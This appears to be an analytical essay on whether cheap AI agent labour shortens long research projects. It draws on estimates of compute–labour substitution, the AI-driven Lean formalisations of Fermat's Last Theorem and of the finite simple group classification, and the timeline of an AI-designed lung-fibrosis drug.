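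Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With equal weight on computing K and labour L, their formula for research effort is

F = (½K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The table gives the result of using 100 times as much labour with the same computing.

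| σ | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times as much |
| 0.89 | 7 times as much |
| 0.5 | Twice as much |
| 0 | No change |

Whitfill and Wu's main estimate is 2.58, which would make labour a very good substitute for computing. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and companies used so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. But when Whitfill and Wu assumed that research depends on experiments close to the size of the best current models, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, and this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Because leading models kept growing, the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests that extra staff could not replace those experiments.

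Neither estimate is reliable. The main one falls from above 1 to 0.89 when computing prices are calculated differently, although Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as similar. For the other estimate, they had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong.

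Later figures suggest that research takes much more computing than they assumed. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on R&D computing went on the final training runs of released models.

| Company | Spending on R&D computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
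| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The other 77% to 90% paid for experiments, synthetic training data, models the companies never released and other research. For OpenAI, this spending was more than nine times the cost of the final runs, compared with a ratio of one-third in the earlier paper, though the two sources may define training differently. Whitfill and Wu's estimates would not be affected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, but they would be if the ratio changed over time.

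Computing is also a large part of total costs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion of its $9.7 billion in 2025 on training models. If staff had been free, the total would have fallen by at most 58%, and probably by much less, because the remaining $5.6 billion also includes the cost of serving customers. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

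Agents need chips to run, but the supply of agent labour is growing faster than the supply of computing. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If labour substitutes easily for computing (σ well above 1), the extra agents can partly make up for the shortage of computing. If it hardly substitutes at all (σ near zero), many of them will be idle for lack of chips. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, bases that rate on the list price of what OpenAI's researchers use, so they evidently still find work for more agents. But they could be using the agents for long projects or for thousands of quick tests.

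Progress also doesn't rise in proportion to effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter, λ, to account for work that parallel researchers duplicate. If progress is proportional to effort raised to the power λ, and λ is one half, 35 times the effort brings about six times the progress. The paper leaves out limits on computing power for experiments, so it can't show whether labour can replace that computing power.

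A single σ for a whole company probably obscures large differences between research directions. If small experiments predict large ones well, agents can run a thousand small experiments with the compute needed for one large one. But an idea whose benefit appears only at scale has to be tested at scale, however carefully agents design the small experiments. Labour is therefore likely to be a poor substitute for compute in many of the directions that are easiest to abandon too early.

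### Two enormous proofs in less than a month

Mathematics needs much less of this kind of experiment, and agents have already finished two mathematical projects that would normally take people years. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community effort to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Buzzard had a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

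In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents did it in 11 days. Anthropic reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 30,300 smaller theorems along the way. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to do next.

In October, Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean code in 24 days.

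Both teams of agents could quickly find out whether a piece of work was right. Lean rejects a faulty proof, and once it accepts a theorem, every other agent can build on it. The agents therefore never had to work for long without feedback, even though the task was huge. They also had to save their progress. In the first attempts on Fermat, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. They succeeded after Peng's team gave them a shared map of which theorems were finished and which depended on them.

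The agents also had a known route to follow, so nobody had to ask whether the direction was worth pursuing. The Fermat team followed a simplified version of Wiles's proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that Axiom gave its agents a plan of the classification. In the formula for how much silence should count, a direction that is certain to work has p = 1, and P stays at 1 however long the silence lasts.

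Wiles had no such certainty. In 1993, a reviewer found a serious gap in the first version of his proof, and he spent a year trying to fix it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor. He was close to giving up when he found that an approach he had discarded earlier could repair the gap.

Even with a known route to follow, Axiom found 34 noteworthy places where its proof had to depart from the published record, one of which required a different argument for an important theorem. AI agents don't always need a known result to aim for either. Anthropic contrasts the Fermat project with recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, which produced new mathematics. Easy checking may therefore matter more than a known route or result, because it lets agents try many approaches without misjudging which ones work.

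The answer depends on whether a "long" project is one that needs a lot of work or one that takes years. In these cases, cheap AI labour made it practical to attempt an enormous proof, but it also cut a project of several years to 11 days. If other fields followed, ambitious projects would become more common and projects lasting years would become rarer.

### A drug that still needs years

Medicine has no equivalent of Lean's automatic proof checking. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking an answer costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative.

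Rentosertib, for example, is a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose its target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from finding the target to choosing a candidate drug. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that after this stage a company moves at "the speed of traffic", the same pace as other drug developers.

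Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a phase III trial. The later dates below are the company's plans, as reported in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026).

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Insilico identifies the target | End of 2019 |
| First phase III patient | September 2026 |
| Last patient joins | November 2028 |
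| First results | December 2029 |
| Approval, if the drug works | September 2030 |

The project would take nearly 11 years. Without AI, the early work would have taken one and a half to three and a half years longer, so AI shortened the project by roughly 12% to 25%. If agents had done the early work instantly, the project would still have taken more than nine years.

The trial needs 320 patients, each treated for 52 weeks at one of about 50 hospitals and clinics. To enrol them all in 26 months, each site has to find about one patient every four months. More sites could speed up enrolment, but AI labour cannot shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

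Cheap discovery could lead companies to abandon more good drugs. Suppose a company can afford one phase III trial a year and a quarter of its candidates work. With two candidates a year, it averages one working drug every two years. With 20, it averages five a year and must leave at least four of them untested. Patients would probably still gain, because the company could pick its best candidate from a longer list. But it would have to rely on small early tests, which often miss real benefits.

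### Waiting for better agents

Faster progress can also discourage funders from starting a project. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. A funder who pays for a project today may find that a rival can do the same work next year for much less.

Suppose a project would take today's agents eight years, and agents become twice as fast every year. The best time to start depends on whether the project can switch to newer agents along the way.

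| Start after | Finish if the project keeps its first agents | Finish if it always uses the newest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 8.0 years | 2.7 years |
| 1 year | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 4.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 3 years | 4.0 years | 3.8 years |
| 4 years | 4.5 years | 4.4 years |

A project that can't switch agents partway through should wait two or three years. A project that can switch should start now if speed is all that matters, but waiting a year would delay its result by only two and a half months and cut the work the funder pays for from 2.7 years to 1.9. If agents cost the same per year throughout, that reduces the labour bill by 29%, so waiting can be sensible unless the result is urgent.

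The saving matters less once labour is already cheap. In the labour-heavy project, agents' work now costs $60,000 out of $4.06 million, so saving 29% of it would cut the total by less than half a percent. A funder might still wait for agents with better judgement, since a direction can fail because the agents chose poor experiments. Funders have much less reason to delay physical tests. If a four-year trial is ready to begin, starting it a year later normally delays the result by a year.

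Companies can also wait for one another's results. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the leaders can learn which ideas worked and skip much of the experimentation. They expected such companies to spend a larger share of their computing on final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to test it.

If everyone waited for better agents, though, those agents would have less to build on. The Fermat agents relied on the human proof and on Mathlib, a library of formal mathematics that volunteers had spent years writing. They might have needed far longer if nobody had started projects like Buzzard's before 2026, even though his five-year grant may look poorly spent in hindsight. No study seems to have measured how often funders delay projects in the hope of better agents.

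### What laboratories' records could settle

Long projects are getting much cheaper where labour is most of the cost and a computer can check each piece soon after an agent finishes it. Formal proofs are the clearest case, and some software projects are similar. Projects that depend on factories, patients or very large training runs are getting only a little cheaper. The effect is hardest to predict for AI ideas that need many medium-sized experiments, because it depends on how well labour can replace computing.

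Laboratories could answer much of this from their own records. For each project, they would need the start and end dates, the labour and computing used, the number of discouraging results before it ended, and the reason it ended. The reason is needed because, if the typical project shrank from twelve months to three, agents might be finishing the work sooner or giving up sooner, and the dates alone would not show which.

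Any comparison of project lengths has to include unfinished projects. A project that began in 2026 can't yet have lasted five years, so an average of completed projects would make recent ones look shorter than they will turn out to be. A fairer measure would be the share of projects still running after six months, before and after a laboratory began to use agents. If cheap labour makes researchers more patient, they should continue labour-heavy projects through more discouraging results than before, while their persistence with compute-heavy projects should change little.

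Some of the records needed to measure how long projects last may soon exist for another purpose. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log the GPU-hours, user, model and type of every computing job, so that outsiders can verify a slowdown in AI development. Adding a project name to each entry would show how long each research direction kept receiving computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of AI research done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how companies divide up their computing. A company that already tracks its computing could probably add project length, which isn't one of these three measurements, with little extra work.
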